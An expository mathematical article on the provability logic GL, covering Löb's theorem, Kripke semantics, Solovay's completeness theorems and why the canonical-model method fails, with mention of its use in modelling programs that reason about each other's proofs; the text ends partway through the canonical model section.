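# The provability logic GL: why it is not canonical, and how it models agents that reason about each other's proofs

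## Provability as a modal operator: Löb's theorem and the axioms of GL

Provability logic is the branch of modal logic that studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. A modal logic extends propositional logic with an operator, written □, which in the best-known systems means "it is necessary that" or "someone knows that". In provability logic, □A means that a fixed mathematical theory proves A. This theory is usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, whose axioms cover zero, the successor function, addition, multiplication and induction. The main system is GL, named after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb. Some texts call it L, G, KW, K4W or PrL.

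GL has one characteristic axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, the modal form of a theorem that Löb published in 1955. An algorithm can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, yet Kuznetsov (2017), in *Logic II*, uses GL as his example of a complete logic for which the usual method of proving completeness fails. Both this failure and an application of GL well outside the foundations of arithmetic depend on Löb's theorem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses GL to work out what two programs do when each can read the other's source code and acts on what it can prove about the other.

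### How arithmetic expresses facts about proofs

The language of PA refers only to numbers, but it can express facts about formulas and proofs if they are coded as numbers. In 1931 Gödel assigned a number to each formula, and to each proof, which is a finite list of formulas. A mechanical check can determine whether the number p codes a correct proof of the formula with number x, and PA can express this relation with an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x). The provability predicate Prov(x) is the formula "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)". If ⌜A⌝ is the Gödel number of the sentence A, then Prov(⌜A⌝) is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when PA proves A.

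If a sentence has a proof, some number encodes that proof, and PA can confirm this by calculation. No finite calculation can confirm in the same way that a sentence is unprovable, because there are infinitely many numbers to rule out.

Coding also makes self-reference possible. The diagonal lemma states that for every arithmetical formula C(x) there is a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝), so B is provably equivalent to the claim that B has the property C. To construct B, let sub(m, n) be the number of the formula obtained by replacing the variable a with the numeral for n in the formula with number m. PA can compute this function. Let k be the number of the formula C(sub(a, a)), and let B be the sentence C(sub(k, k)), obtained by replacing a with the numeral for k. By the definition of sub, the Gödel number of B is sub(k, k), so B attributes C to its own Gödel number.

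Gödel needed only one instance of the lemma, with "is not provable" for C. According to Smorynski's *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (1981), Rosser published the lemma for arbitrary formulas C in 1939, and Montague published its most general version in 1962. Gödel's instance gives a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). If PA proved G, it could verify that proof by calculation and would therefore also prove Prov(⌜G⌝), which contradicts G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to its own unprovability in PA, G is true.

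### Henkin's question

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a formula that expresses its own provability is "provable or independent". Gödel's sentence, which expresses its own unprovability, would be false if it were provable, and that settles its status. The same argument does not settle the status of a sentence H with H ↔ Prov(⌜H⌝). If PA proves H, then H is true, and if PA does not prove H, then H is false. Neither case is contradictory. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, call the question almost whimsical and point out that Gödel's 1931 paper already contained everything needed to ask it.

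Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. He accepted a formula as expressing provability if PA proves it of exactly those numbers that code theorems of PA. Henkin then suggested a simpler version of Kreisel's example, which *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* (Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye, 2023) presents as follows. Let t be a term whose value is the number of the sentence "t ≠ t and Prov(t)". Let Prov*(x) be the predicate "x ≠ t and Prov(x)". This predicate passes Kreisel's test because the only sentence it excludes is self-contradictory and so has no proof. But Prov*(t) is that same sentence, so it attributes Prov* to itself and PA refutes it.

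In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that such a predicate expresses a different proposition from "x is provable", even if the two hold of the same sentences, and that the case of the ordinary predicate remained open. His objection has a mathematical basis, because Prov* violates a rule that any reasonable notion of proof obeys, that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. The contradiction 0 = 1 implies every sentence, including the one with number t. If the rule held for Prov*, PA could therefore derive "0 = 1 is not provable*" from "the sentence with number t is not provable*", and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel had shown to be impossible.

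Kreisel's sentence might be refutable because of how it refers to itself, not because of the predicate. Grabmayr and colleagues give some support to this suspicion, since the standard diagonal construction, applied to Prov*, produces a different sentence, which is provable. They call Kreisel's sentence an accidental case of self-reference. But Halbach and Visser report that after a further adjustment of the predicate, even the standard construction yields a refutable sentence. So Kreisel's test was too weak, and an answer to Henkin needed stricter conditions on the predicate.

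### The derivability conditions and Löb's proof

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, supplied such conditions. He listed five, adapting a more complicated set from Hilbert and Bernays's textbook of 1939, and later logicians found that three are enough. With □A as shorthand for Prov(⌜A⌝), these three derivability conditions are:

- **D1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **D2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
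- **D3.** PA proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because PA can check any actual proof by calculation. D2, the rule that Prov* breaks, holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when one line is added. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA, and it takes the most work to prove.

D1 applies only to sentences that PA proves with no outstanding assumptions. It differs from the implication A → □A, which PA does not prove for every A. For example, Gödel's sentence G is true but unprovable, so G → □G is false.

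Löb's theorem now reads: if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". Suppose that PA proves □A → A. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → A), by the diagonal lemma, with "if x is provable, then A" for C(x).
2. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 3 by D2 again.
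5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → A, from line 6 and the supposition □A → A.
8. L, from line 7, because line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □L, from line 8 by D1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The supposition is first used at line 7. The earlier lines hold for any A, even a false one, so PA always proves that if L is provable, so is A. The supposition lets PA replace "A is provable" with "A". PA then proves that if L is provable, A is true, which is the sentence L itself.

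Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. Henkin's sentence H satisfies H ↔ □H, and the direction □H → H is enough to conclude that PA proves H. Löb's first draft treated only this sentence, and the referee, who was Henkin according to Halbach and Visser, suggested the general statement.

Löb's answer was that every sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, regardless of the numbering of formulas or the method of construction, as long as the predicate meets the three conditions. These conditions don't define provability, since the predicate "x = x", which holds of every number, also satisfies them. But because Löb was showing that all such sentences are provable, he only needed conditions that every acceptable provability predicate meets, and it does no harm if other predicates meet them too.

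### Why the theorem is surprising

Logicians call □A → A a reflection formula. It means that if PA proves A, then A is true. Anyone who trusts PA accepts every such formula, and rightly, since PA proves only truths about the natural numbers. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A only when it already proves A, in which case the implication follows from A alone.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, a proof in PA of the reflection formula "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" could be turned mechanically into a PA proof of the conjecture. Proving the formula is therefore not an easier first step towards proving the conjecture. For a sentence that PA refutes, such as 0 = 1, the reflection formula amounts to the claim that PA does not prove that sentence, and PA cannot prove this claim if it is consistent.

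The proof of Löb's theorem resembles a paradox in ordinary language, which Löb described at the end of his paper. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is ...". Suppose B is true. Then what it states holds, and its condition is met, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, so is A. That is what B states, so B is true, and therefore so is A. This reasoning proves every sentence, and unlike most familiar paradoxes, it does not need negation. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because provability is weaker than truth. The paradox moves from "B is true" to B without restriction, but line 7 of the proof of Löb's theorem moves from "A is provable" to A, which is allowed only where PA has already proved the reflection formula for A.

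### The language, axioms and rules of GL

The derivability conditions look like modal principles already, and GL takes them as such. Its formulas consist of propositional letters p, q, ..., the constant ⊥ for a contradiction, the usual connectives, and □. The negation ¬A abbreviates A → ⊥, and ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A, so that ◇A means that PA does not prove the negation of A. The axioms are all formulas of these forms:

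- every propositional tautology;
- the distribution axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- the Löb axiom □(□A → A) → □A.

GL has two rules. Modus ponens derives B from A → B and A. Necessitation derives □A from A and, like D1, applies only to theorems, not to assumptions. Without the Löb axiom, GL would be the basic modal logic K.

Replacing each letter with a sentence of PA and each box with the provability predicate turns a formula of GL into a sentence of arithmetic. Every theorem of GL then becomes a theorem of PA. The distribution axiom becomes D2 and necessitation becomes D1. The Löb axiom becomes Löb's theorem formalized as an implication inside PA, which needs its own proof. Halbach and Visser give a short proof that applies Löb's theorem to its own formalization. Let X be the sentence □(□A → A) → □A, and reason in PA. Assume □X and □(□A → A). By D3, the second assumption gives □□(□A → A).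 By D2, this and □X give □□A. Applying D2 again, to □□A and the second assumption, gives □A. So PA proves that □X implies X, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X.

In 1976, Robert Solovay proved the much harder result that GL also captures every such principle that PA proves. His proof uses the possible-world models of GL.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Timothy Smiley first stated the Löb axiom as a modal principle in 1963, in a paper on the logical basis of ethics that did not consider arithmetic. Logicians began studying provability seriously using modal logic only in the early 1970s.

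### Two derivations

The axioms of GL do not include the third derivability condition, □A → □□A. Dick de Jongh found that it follows from the other axioms, by applying the Löb axiom to the conjunction A ∧ □A. *Models of the Polymodal Provability Logic* (Icard, 2008) follows the older practice of listing it as an axiom alongside Löb's.

1. A → (□B → B). Assume A and □B. Since B implies A, □B implies □A, and A together with □A is B.
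2. □A → □(□B → B), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□B → B) → □B, the Löb axiom for B.
4. □A → □B, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □B → □□A, because B implies □A.
6. □A → □□A, from lines 4 and 5.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from the Löb axiom. Substituting ⊥ for A gives □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is by definition ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, this instance is □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which means that if PA proves its own consistency, PA is inconsistent. PA itself proves this conditional, because it is a theorem of GL.

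Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which perhaps makes it less mysterious. Kuznetsov describes Löb's theorem as the second incompleteness theorem for the theory PA + ¬A. Suppose that PA proves □A → A. Then PA + ¬A proves ¬□A, which states that PA does not prove A. But PA fails to prove A exactly when PA + ¬A is consistent. So PA + ¬A proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Therefore PA proves A.

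If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in PA, even 0 = 1. A contradiction implies everything, so GL proves □⊥ → □A for every A, and also its contrapositive, ¬□A → ¬□⊥. If PA proved ¬□A for any A, it would therefore prove ¬□⊥, and so would be inconsistent.

### Why reflection cannot be an axiom

Most modal logics of necessity or knowledge contain □A → A as an axiom, because whatever is necessary or known is true. Adding this axiom to GL for every A would make every formula a theorem, including ⊥. Necessitation would give □(□A → A), the Löb axiom would then give □A, and the new axiom would give A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that GL, like PA, proves the reflection formula □A → A only when it also proves A.

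In 1933, more than twenty years before Löb's paper, Gödel interpreted intuitionistic logic in the modal system S4, which contains the reflection axiom. He warned that the box of S4 cannot mean provability in a fixed formal system that includes arithmetic, because such a system would prove the reflection formula for 0 ≠ 0, and so its own consistency.

Reflection causes the problem only in combination with necessitation. All the reflection formulas are true of PA. Solovay showed that adding them to the theorems of GL and dropping necessitation gives a system, which Icard calls GLS, that contains exactly the true modal principles about provability, whether or not PA proves them. In GLS, □A → A is a theorem but □(□A → A) in general is not, which is the right result for a theory that is sound but cannot prove its own soundness.

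### Adding consistency from outside: the theories PA+n

If PA cannot prove a statement about itself, we can add that statement as an axiom. Barasz and colleagues use a tower of theories built this way, where PA+0 is PA and PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom that PA+n is consistent. So PA+1 is PA with the axiom ¬□⊥.

PA+1 is inconsistent if PA proves that ¬□⊥ leads to a contradiction, that is, if PA proves □⊥. The consistency of PA+1 is therefore expressed by ¬□□⊥. In general, PA+n is inconsistent exactly when □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ holds, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row, so the axiom that characterizes PA+n is ¬□ⁿ⊥. This axiom implies the earlier axioms of the tower, because □A → □□A lets us add boxes in front of □⊥.

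A theory with one extra axiom proves A exactly when the original theory proves that the axiom implies A. The language of GL can therefore express "PA+n proves A" as □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → A), where □ still means provability in PA. For n = 0, the condition ¬⊥ is always true, so the formula reduces to □A.

A single step up the tower makes a practical difference. PA proves no unprovability claims, but PA+1 proves ¬□A for every sentence A that PA refutes. If PA proves ¬A, then by D1 it also proves that ¬A is provable. It therefore proves that a proof of A would make PA inconsistent, which the axiom of PA+1 rules out. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. PA proves that the program defects, but it takes PA+1 to prove that PA has no proof that the program cooperates. They call this distinction essential.

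No theory in the tower reaches its own consistency, and one substitution in the Löb axiom shows why. Put □ⁿ⊥ for A:

□(□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥) → □ⁿ⁺¹⊥.

The formula inside the first box is equivalent to ¬□ⁿ⊥ → ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥, so the left-hand side means that PA+n proves its own consistency. The right-hand side means that PA+n is inconsistent. Since PA is sound, all the theories in the tower are consistent, and each proves something that the one below it does not.

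## Possible-world models of GL and the match with arithmetic

Deriving a formula from the axioms proves that it is a theorem of GL, but failing to find a derivation does not prove that none exists. To prove that a formula is not a theorem, logicians use possible-world models, also called Kripke models after Saul Kripke. These models also yield an algorithm for deciding which formulas are theorems, and Solovay based his proof about GL and arithmetic on them.

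### Frames, models and validity

A frame is a non-empty set of worlds with an accessibility relation R between them. If wRv, then w "sees" v. A model adds a valuation, which fixes the worlds at which each propositional letter is true. At every world ⊥ is false and the connectives have their usual meaning. The clause for the box is the only one that looks beyond the world itself:

□A is true at w if and only if A is true at every world that w sees.

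So ◇A is true at w if w sees at least one world where A is true. A world that sees no worlds is called an end world, and □A is true there for every A, even ⊥.

A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world in every model on that frame. The distribution axiom is valid on every frame, and both rules of GL preserve validity. The Löb axiom is not valid on every frame. For example, it fails on a frame with a single world that sees itself. If p is false at that world, then □p is false, so □p → p is true, and so is □(□p → p). The Löb axiom for p, □(□p → p) → □p, is therefore false there.

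When the box means provability, we can think of a world as a consistent account of arithmetic that may be wrong about which proofs exist. By Gödel's second theorem, PA remains consistent if we add the false axiom □⊥, which means "PA is inconsistent". An end world is like an account that includes this axiom.

### Which frames make the Löb axiom valid

The Löb axiom is valid on a frame exactly when the accessibility relation is transitive and conversely well-founded. Transitive means that if w sees u and u sees v, then w sees v. Conversely well-founded means there is no infinite sequence of worlds each of which sees the next. The worlds in such a sequence need not be distinct, so a world that sees itself violates the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the result without proof, but the proof is short.

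Suppose first that the relation has both properties, and that □(□p → p) is true at w but □p is false there. Then w sees a world where p is false. Among all such worlds there must be one, u, that sees none of them, because otherwise we could step from one to the next forever. By transitivity, w sees every world that u sees, so p is true at all of those worlds by the choice of u. This makes □p true at u. Since w sees u, □p → p is also true at u. So p is true at u, which contradicts the choice of u.

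For the other direction, suppose that one of the properties is missing. We then need a valuation that makes the axiom false somewhere.

- **The relation is not transitive.** Then there are worlds with wRu and uRv where w does not see v. Let p be false at u and v and true everywhere else. At u, □p is false because u sees v, so □p → p is true at u. At every other world that w sees, p is true, and so is □p → p. Hence □(□p → p) is true at w, while □p is false there because w sees u.
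- **The relation is not conversely well-founded.** Then there is an infinite sequence w₀, w₁, w₂, ... in which each world sees the next. Let p be false at the worlds of the sequence and true elsewhere. Each world in the sequence sees another where p is false, so □p is false at all of them, and □p → p is true at every world of the frame. At w₀, then, □(□p → p) is true and □p is false.

The condition explains why reflection is incompatible with GL. The formula □p → p is valid on exactly those frames in which every world is accessible from itself, and on a frame for GL no world is. Every path along the accessibility relation of a frame for GL must stop, so the frame has an end world, and there □⊥ → ⊥ is false. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ is therefore not valid on any frame for GL.

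### Completeness and decidability

Every theorem of GL is therefore valid on all transitive, conversely well-founded frames. In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved the converse, that every formula valid on all these frames is a theorem of GL. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he did not know of GL's significance for arithmetic, and Dick de Jongh and Saul Kripke found the same result independently.

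Segerberg's proof has to work around the failure of the standard method, and it gives a stronger result. If GL does not prove a formula, the formula is false at the root of some finite transitive irreflexive tree. In such a tree, the root sees every other world, no world sees itself, and if two different worlds see a common world, one of them sees the other. Any finite transitive irreflexive frame is conversely well-founded, because an infinite walk through finitely many worlds would have to return to some world, which by transitivity would then see itself.

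There are infinitely many finite trees, so we need to bound their size to get an algorithm with a known running time. Suppose that A is false at the root of a tree. Wherever a subformula □B of A is false, we need only one world where B is false to witness this. We can choose a witness that sees no world where B is false. Then □B is true at the witness and at every later world on that branch, so □B needs no more witnesses there. A branch therefore has no more steps than A has subformulas of the form □B, and each world needs at most one immediate successor for each of them. Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026), in *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, use a similar count to show that a systematic search for a proof in GL always ends.

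A search that follows one branch at a time has to keep only that branch in memory. This puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. The problem is also PSPACE-complete, meaning no problem in the class is harder. The same holds for the modal logics K, T and S4, so the Löb axiom does not make the decision problem harder in this sense. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem, but no one has ruled one out.

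### Closed formulas on the chain

Closed formulas, which contain no letters, express statements such as "PA is consistent" and "PA does not prove that PA is consistent". Because they have no letters to interpret, a frame alone determines their truth at each world, and a single frame is enough for all of them. This frame is the chain, whose worlds are 0, 1, 2, ..., with each world seeing exactly the smaller numbers. It is transitive, and it is conversely well-founded because one cannot count down forever from a natural number.

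□⊥ is true at world 0, which sees no worlds. It is false at every other world, because each sees world 0, where ⊥ is false. □□⊥ is true at the worlds that see only worlds where □⊥ is true, which are 0 and 1. In general, □ⁿ⊥ is true exactly at the worlds below n. The following table gives other examples.

| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Worlds 3, 4, ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
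| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | true |

The rows for □⊥ and □¬□⊥ agree. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem again: PA proves its own consistency exactly if it is inconsistent.

The value of every closed formula is eventually constant along the chain. If A is true at every world, so is □A. Otherwise, let m be the first world where A is false. World m and the worlds below it see only worlds where A is true, so □A is true at them. All worlds above m see m, so □A is false at them. Thus □A has the same values as □ᵐ⁺¹⊥, regardless of A's values above m. A closed formula is built from ⊥ and such boxed formulas with finitely many connectives, so its value is also eventually constant. If it has at most d boxes nested inside one another, its value is constant from world d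 on.

The same argument shows that every closed formula agrees on the whole chain with a Boolean combination of the formulas □ⁿ⊥. The formula □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ᵏ⊥ is true only at world k, so for any finite set of worlds, a finite disjunction of these formulas is true at exactly those worlds, and its negation is true at exactly the others.

Any closed formula that is false somewhere in a finite tree is also false somewhere on the chain. To see this, give each end world of the tree height 0, and give every other world a height one greater than the greatest height among the worlds it sees. A world of height h > 0 then sees a world of height h − 1, and so on down to 0. By transitivity, it sees worlds of every smaller height, and it sees no others. A closed formula therefore has the same truth value at a world of height h as at world h on the chain. By Segerberg's theorem, it follows that GL proves a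 closed formula exactly when the formula is valid on the chain.

Two closed formulas with the same values on the chain are thus provably equivalent in GL. It follows that every closed formula is equivalent to a Boolean combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) describes this normal form theorem as a well-known property of GL.

### Reading the tower of theories off the chain

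The worlds of the chain correspond to the theories PA+n. The axiom that characterizes PA+n, ¬□ⁿ⊥, is true exactly at the worlds from n on. More generally, PA+n proves a closed formula A exactly when A is true at all worlds from n on.

If A is true at all these worlds, then ¬□ⁿ⊥ → A is valid on the chain. GL and PA both prove this formula, so PA+n proves A.

Now suppose A is false at some world k ≥ n. The formula □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵏ⊥ is false only at k, so A implies it on the whole chain, and PA proves this implication. If PA+n proved A, then PA+k, which is at least as strong, would prove □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵏ⊥. Since ¬□ᵏ⊥ is an axiom of PA+k, PA+k would then prove ¬□ᵏ⁺¹⊥, which expresses its own consistency. No theory in the tower proves its own consistency, so PA+n does not prove A.

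In the table, □□⊥ → □⊥ is false at world 1 and true from world 2 on. PA+2 proves it, while PA and PA+1 do not. A closed formula with at most d nested boxes has the same truth value at every world from d on, so PA+d either proves or refutes it. Since all these theories are sound, that value is also the formula's truth value as a statement about arithmetic. We can find it by filling in a table for worlds 0 to d, and we can use the same method to compute the moves of the programs that Barasz and colleagues study.

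Some arithmetical sentences are not decided by any theory in the tower. Barasz and colleagues give the example of the sentence that PA+ω is consistent, where PA+ω is the theory containing the axioms of every PA+n. This sentence is therefore not equivalent to any closed formula.

The chain is also insufficient once letters come in. Consider the formula

□(□p → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p).

For the formula to be false at a world on the chain, that world would have to see a world i where □p is true and q is false, and a world j where q and □q are true and p is false. Since q is false at i and true at j, they are different worlds, so on the chain one must see the other. If i sees j, then □p at i makes p true at j, which is a contradiction. If j sees i, then □q at j makes q true at i, which is also a contradiction. But in a tree whose root sees two end worlds that do not see each other, we can choose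 the valuation so that one serves as i and the other as j. The formula is then false at the root, so GL does not prove it.

Adding this formula to GL as an axiom gives GL.3, the logic of the chain. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) shows that, for a large class of theories, GL.3 contains exactly the principles that the theory proves whenever the letters stand for closed formulas. Barasz and colleagues cite in a footnote a folk theorem that the frames for GL "correspond to ordinal chains". This is correct for closed formulas, which are all they need, but not in general, because the tree with two end worlds is also a frame for GL.

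### Solovay's first theorem

An arithmetical reading of a modal formula is a translation of it into a sentence of PA. Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula A if and only if PA proves every arithmetical reading of A.

The direction from GL to PA follows from Löb's work. For the other direction, we must show that if GL does not prove a formula A, then there is a reading of A that PA does not prove. By Segerberg's theorem, there is a finite tree with worlds 1, ..., N, where 1 is the root and A is false at 1. Solovay found a way to reproduce this tree inside arithmetic, with sentences in place of worlds.

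Solovay first adds a world 0 that sees all the others. He then defines a function f from the natural numbers to the worlds, starting at 0. At each step m, f moves to a world j if the current world sees j and m codes a proof in PA of the sentence "the limit of f is not j". Otherwise, f stays where it is. A number codes a proof of at most one sentence, so at most one move is possible at each step. The tree is finite and f never goes back, so f moves only finitely often and must have a limit. The definition of f refers to sentences about f itself, which the diagonal lemma makes legitimate.

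Let λᵢ be the sentence "the limit of f is i". *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (2023) points out that these sentences are logically simple, because each combines the claim that f reaches i, which a computation can confirm if it is true, with the claim that f never leaves i, which is true if no counterexample exists. The proof uses four facts about these sentences.

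1. PA proves that exactly one of λ₀, ..., λ_N is true.
2. If i sees j, PA proves λᵢ → ◇λⱼ. A provable sentence has infinitely many proofs, since one can always add superfluous lines. If PA refuted λⱼ, then f, sitting at i, would sooner or later come across such a proof and move to j.
3. If i is not 0, PA proves that λᵢ implies □(λⱼ ∨ λₖ ∨ ...), where j, k, ... are the worlds that i sees. Once f has reached i, PA can confirm this by calculation, and so proves that the limit is i or a world that i sees. But f moved to i only because PA proved that the limit is not i.
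4. λ₀ is true. If the limit were some other world i, f would have moved there because of a proof that its limit is not i. PA proves only truths, so the limit would not be i after all.

The fourth fact and the soundness of PA imply that f never moves, but PA cannot prove this. If PA proved λ₀, then by the second fact it would also prove ◇λ₁, a statement of unprovability, and therefore its own consistency. For each node of the tree, it is consistent with PA that f ends up there.

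We interpret each letter p as the disjunction of the sentences λᵢ for the worlds i where p is true, and write B* for the resulting interpretation of a formula B. For every world i other than 0, PA proves λᵢ → B* if B is true at i, and λᵢ → ¬B* if B is false at i. The proof is by induction on B, and only the box case uses the facts above. If □B is true at i, then B is true at every world j that i sees, so PA proves that the disjunction of the sentences λⱼ for those worlds implies B*. By the third fact, λᵢ implies that this disjunction is provable, and therefore that B* is provable. If □B is false at i, then i sees some j where B is false, so PA proves λⱼ → ¬B*. A proof of B* would then give a proof of ¬λⱼ, but by the second fact λᵢ implies that ¬λⱼ is not provable.

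Since A is false at world 1, PA proves λ₁ → ¬A*. If PA also proved A*, it would refute λ₁. But λ₀ is true and implies ◇λ₁, which means that PA does not refute λ₁. So PA does not prove A*, which is what Solovay needed to show.

The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a simple application. In a model with three worlds, where the root sees two end worlds and p is true at only one of them, the formula □p ∨ □¬p is false at the root. So there is an arithmetical sentence S for which PA does not prove □S ∨ □¬S. If PA proved S or ¬S, it would also prove that it did so, and would therefore prove the disjunction. PA therefore leaves S undecided, which is an instance of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In Solovay's construction, S is the sentence that f ends at the world where p is true.

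### How far the match extends

Solovay's theorem relies on little that is specific to PA. De Jongh, Jumelet and Montagna showed in 1991 that it holds for every theory that meets two conditions. First, the theory must include a weak form of induction and the statement that 2ˣ exists for every x. Second, it must not prove that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists when there is none. The second condition excludes, for example, PA with the added axiom □⊥. This theory is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so its provability logic contains □⊥, which is not a theorem of GL. It is still open whether GL is also the provability logic of certain weaker theories that do not prove that 2ˣ always exists.

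Theories of very different strength have the same provability logic, so GL cannot be used to distinguish them.

For four decades, every proof of the theorem relied on self-referential sentences of Solovay's kind. In *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points* (2017), Pakhomov gave what he believed to be the first essentially different proof. He illustrates it with the formula ◇u ∧ ◇v → ◇(u ∧ v), which GL does not prove. To find a reading that PA does not prove, we need two sentences that PA can refute together but not separately. Pakhomov takes for v the sentence "there is a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and the super-logarithm of the smallest one is even", and for u the same sentence with "odd". The super-logarithm of x is, roughly, the height of the tallest tower of 2s that does not exceed x. The two sentences exclude each other, and neither refers to itself. The proof that they work still depends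 on self-reference indirectly, because it uses Gödel's second theorem and later results that depend on the diagonal lemma.

Becker and Sierra Miranda keep Solovay's climbing function but replace the tree. They treat the search for a proof as a game between a verifier and a refuter. If GL does not prove a formula, the refuter has a winning strategy, which forms a finite tree that they embed in arithmetic without using Segerberg's theorem. For GL, this gives another proof of a known result. The method is more useful for logics with several provability operators that no class of frames describes. They use it to reprove the analogous theorem for one such logic, ER.

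The match between GL and PA relies on PA's ability to imitate every finite tree, which a propositional logic lacks. In *Provability Models*, Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda (2025) consider reading □A as "L proves A", where L is a modal logic that includes GL instead of a theory of arithmetic. Every theorem of GL is still correct under this reading, but whatever L is, some non-theorems also come out correct. They restore the match by giving each world of a frame its own logic and counting □A as true at a world if A is provable in the logic of every world accessible from it. The frame then no longer has to be conversely well-founded, provided that each of these logics obeys Löb's rule, which derives A from □A → A.

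### Solovay's second theorem: the true principles

A formula can be true under every arithmetical reading even if PA does not prove all of those readings. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ is an example, and so is every reflection formula □B → B where B is not a theorem of GL. Solovay's second theorem is that the formulas true under every reading are exactly the theorems of GLS, which adds all reflection formulas to the theorems of GL and has modus ponens as its only rule.

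Since PA is sound, all theorems of GLS are true under every reading. For the converse, suppose that GLS does not prove A. A has finitely many subformulas of the form □B, each with a reflection formula □B → B. GL cannot prove that these reflection formulas together imply A, because GLS would then prove A by modus ponens. So there is a finite tree with a root where all the reflection formulas are true and A is false.

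Solovay's function turns this tree into arithmetic as before, except that world 0 now copies the root, so the reading of a letter includes λ₀ whenever the letter is true at the root. Then, for every subformula B of A, λ₀ implies B* if B is true at the root, and ¬B* if B is false there. If □B is true at the root, B is true at all the worlds that the root sees, and by the reflection formula it is true at the root as well. So B* follows from each of the sentences λ₀, ..., λ_N, and since PA proves that one of them holds, PA proves B*. If □B is false at the root, the earlier argument applies, because world 0 sees every world that the root sees. Since A is false at the root, λ₀ implies ¬A*. λ₀ is true, so this reading of A is false, whereas the construction in the first theorem gave a reading that PA cannot prove.

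The argument also gives a test for membership in GLS. A formula A is in GLS exactly when GL proves that the reflection formulas □B → B, for all boxed subformulas □B of A, together imply A. Since GL is decidable, so is GLS. GLS proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at every world of the chain from some world on.

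## Why GL is not canonical

Segerberg's theorem gives each non-theorem of GL its own finite countermodel. For most familiar modal logics, the standard completeness proof instead builds one large model in which every non-theorem fails somewhere. According to Goldblatt, Hodkinson and Venema (2003), in *On Canonical Modal Logics That Are Not Elementarily Determined*, Lemmon and Scott introduced this construction in the mid-1960s, and Cresswell and Makinson found it independently. They were extending a method of Leon Henkin. The last step of the standard proof fails for GL.

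### Worlds made of formulas

Let L be a modal logic that contains K and is closed under modus ponens, necessitation and substitution of formulas for letters. A set of formulas is consistent with L if L does not prove the negation of any finite conjunction of its members. It is maximal consistent if it also contains A or ¬A for every formula A. Such a set contains every theorem of L, and if it contains A and A → B, it contains B. It can contain A without containing □A, because necessitation applies only to theorems.

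Every consistent set is part of a maximal consistent one. We can build such a set by going through a list of all formulas and adding each formula or its negation, whichever keeps the set consistent. At least one of them does, because if both additions made the set inconsistent in L, it would already have been inconsistent. The final set is consistent, since an inconsistency would involve only finitely many formulas and would have appeared at some finite stage.

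The worlds of the canonical frame of L are the maximal consistent sets. A world x sees a world y if y contains every formula A for which x contains □A. The canonical model adds a valuation that makes each letter true at the worlds that contain it.

In this model, every formula, not just every letter, is true at exactly the worlds that contain it. The proof is by induction on the formula, and only the box case needs an argument. If x contains □B, then every world that x sees contains B, so □B is true at x. If x does not contain □B, we need a world that x sees and that contains ¬B. Let S be the set of all formulas C for which x contains □C, together with ¬B. If S were inconsistent, L would prove C₁ ∧ ... ∧ Cₖ → B for some C₁, ..., Cₖ with each □Cᵢ in x. By necessitation and distribution, L would then prove □C₁ ∧ ... ∧ □Cₖ → □B, and x would contain □B. So S is consistent, and any maximal consistent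 set that includes S is such a world.

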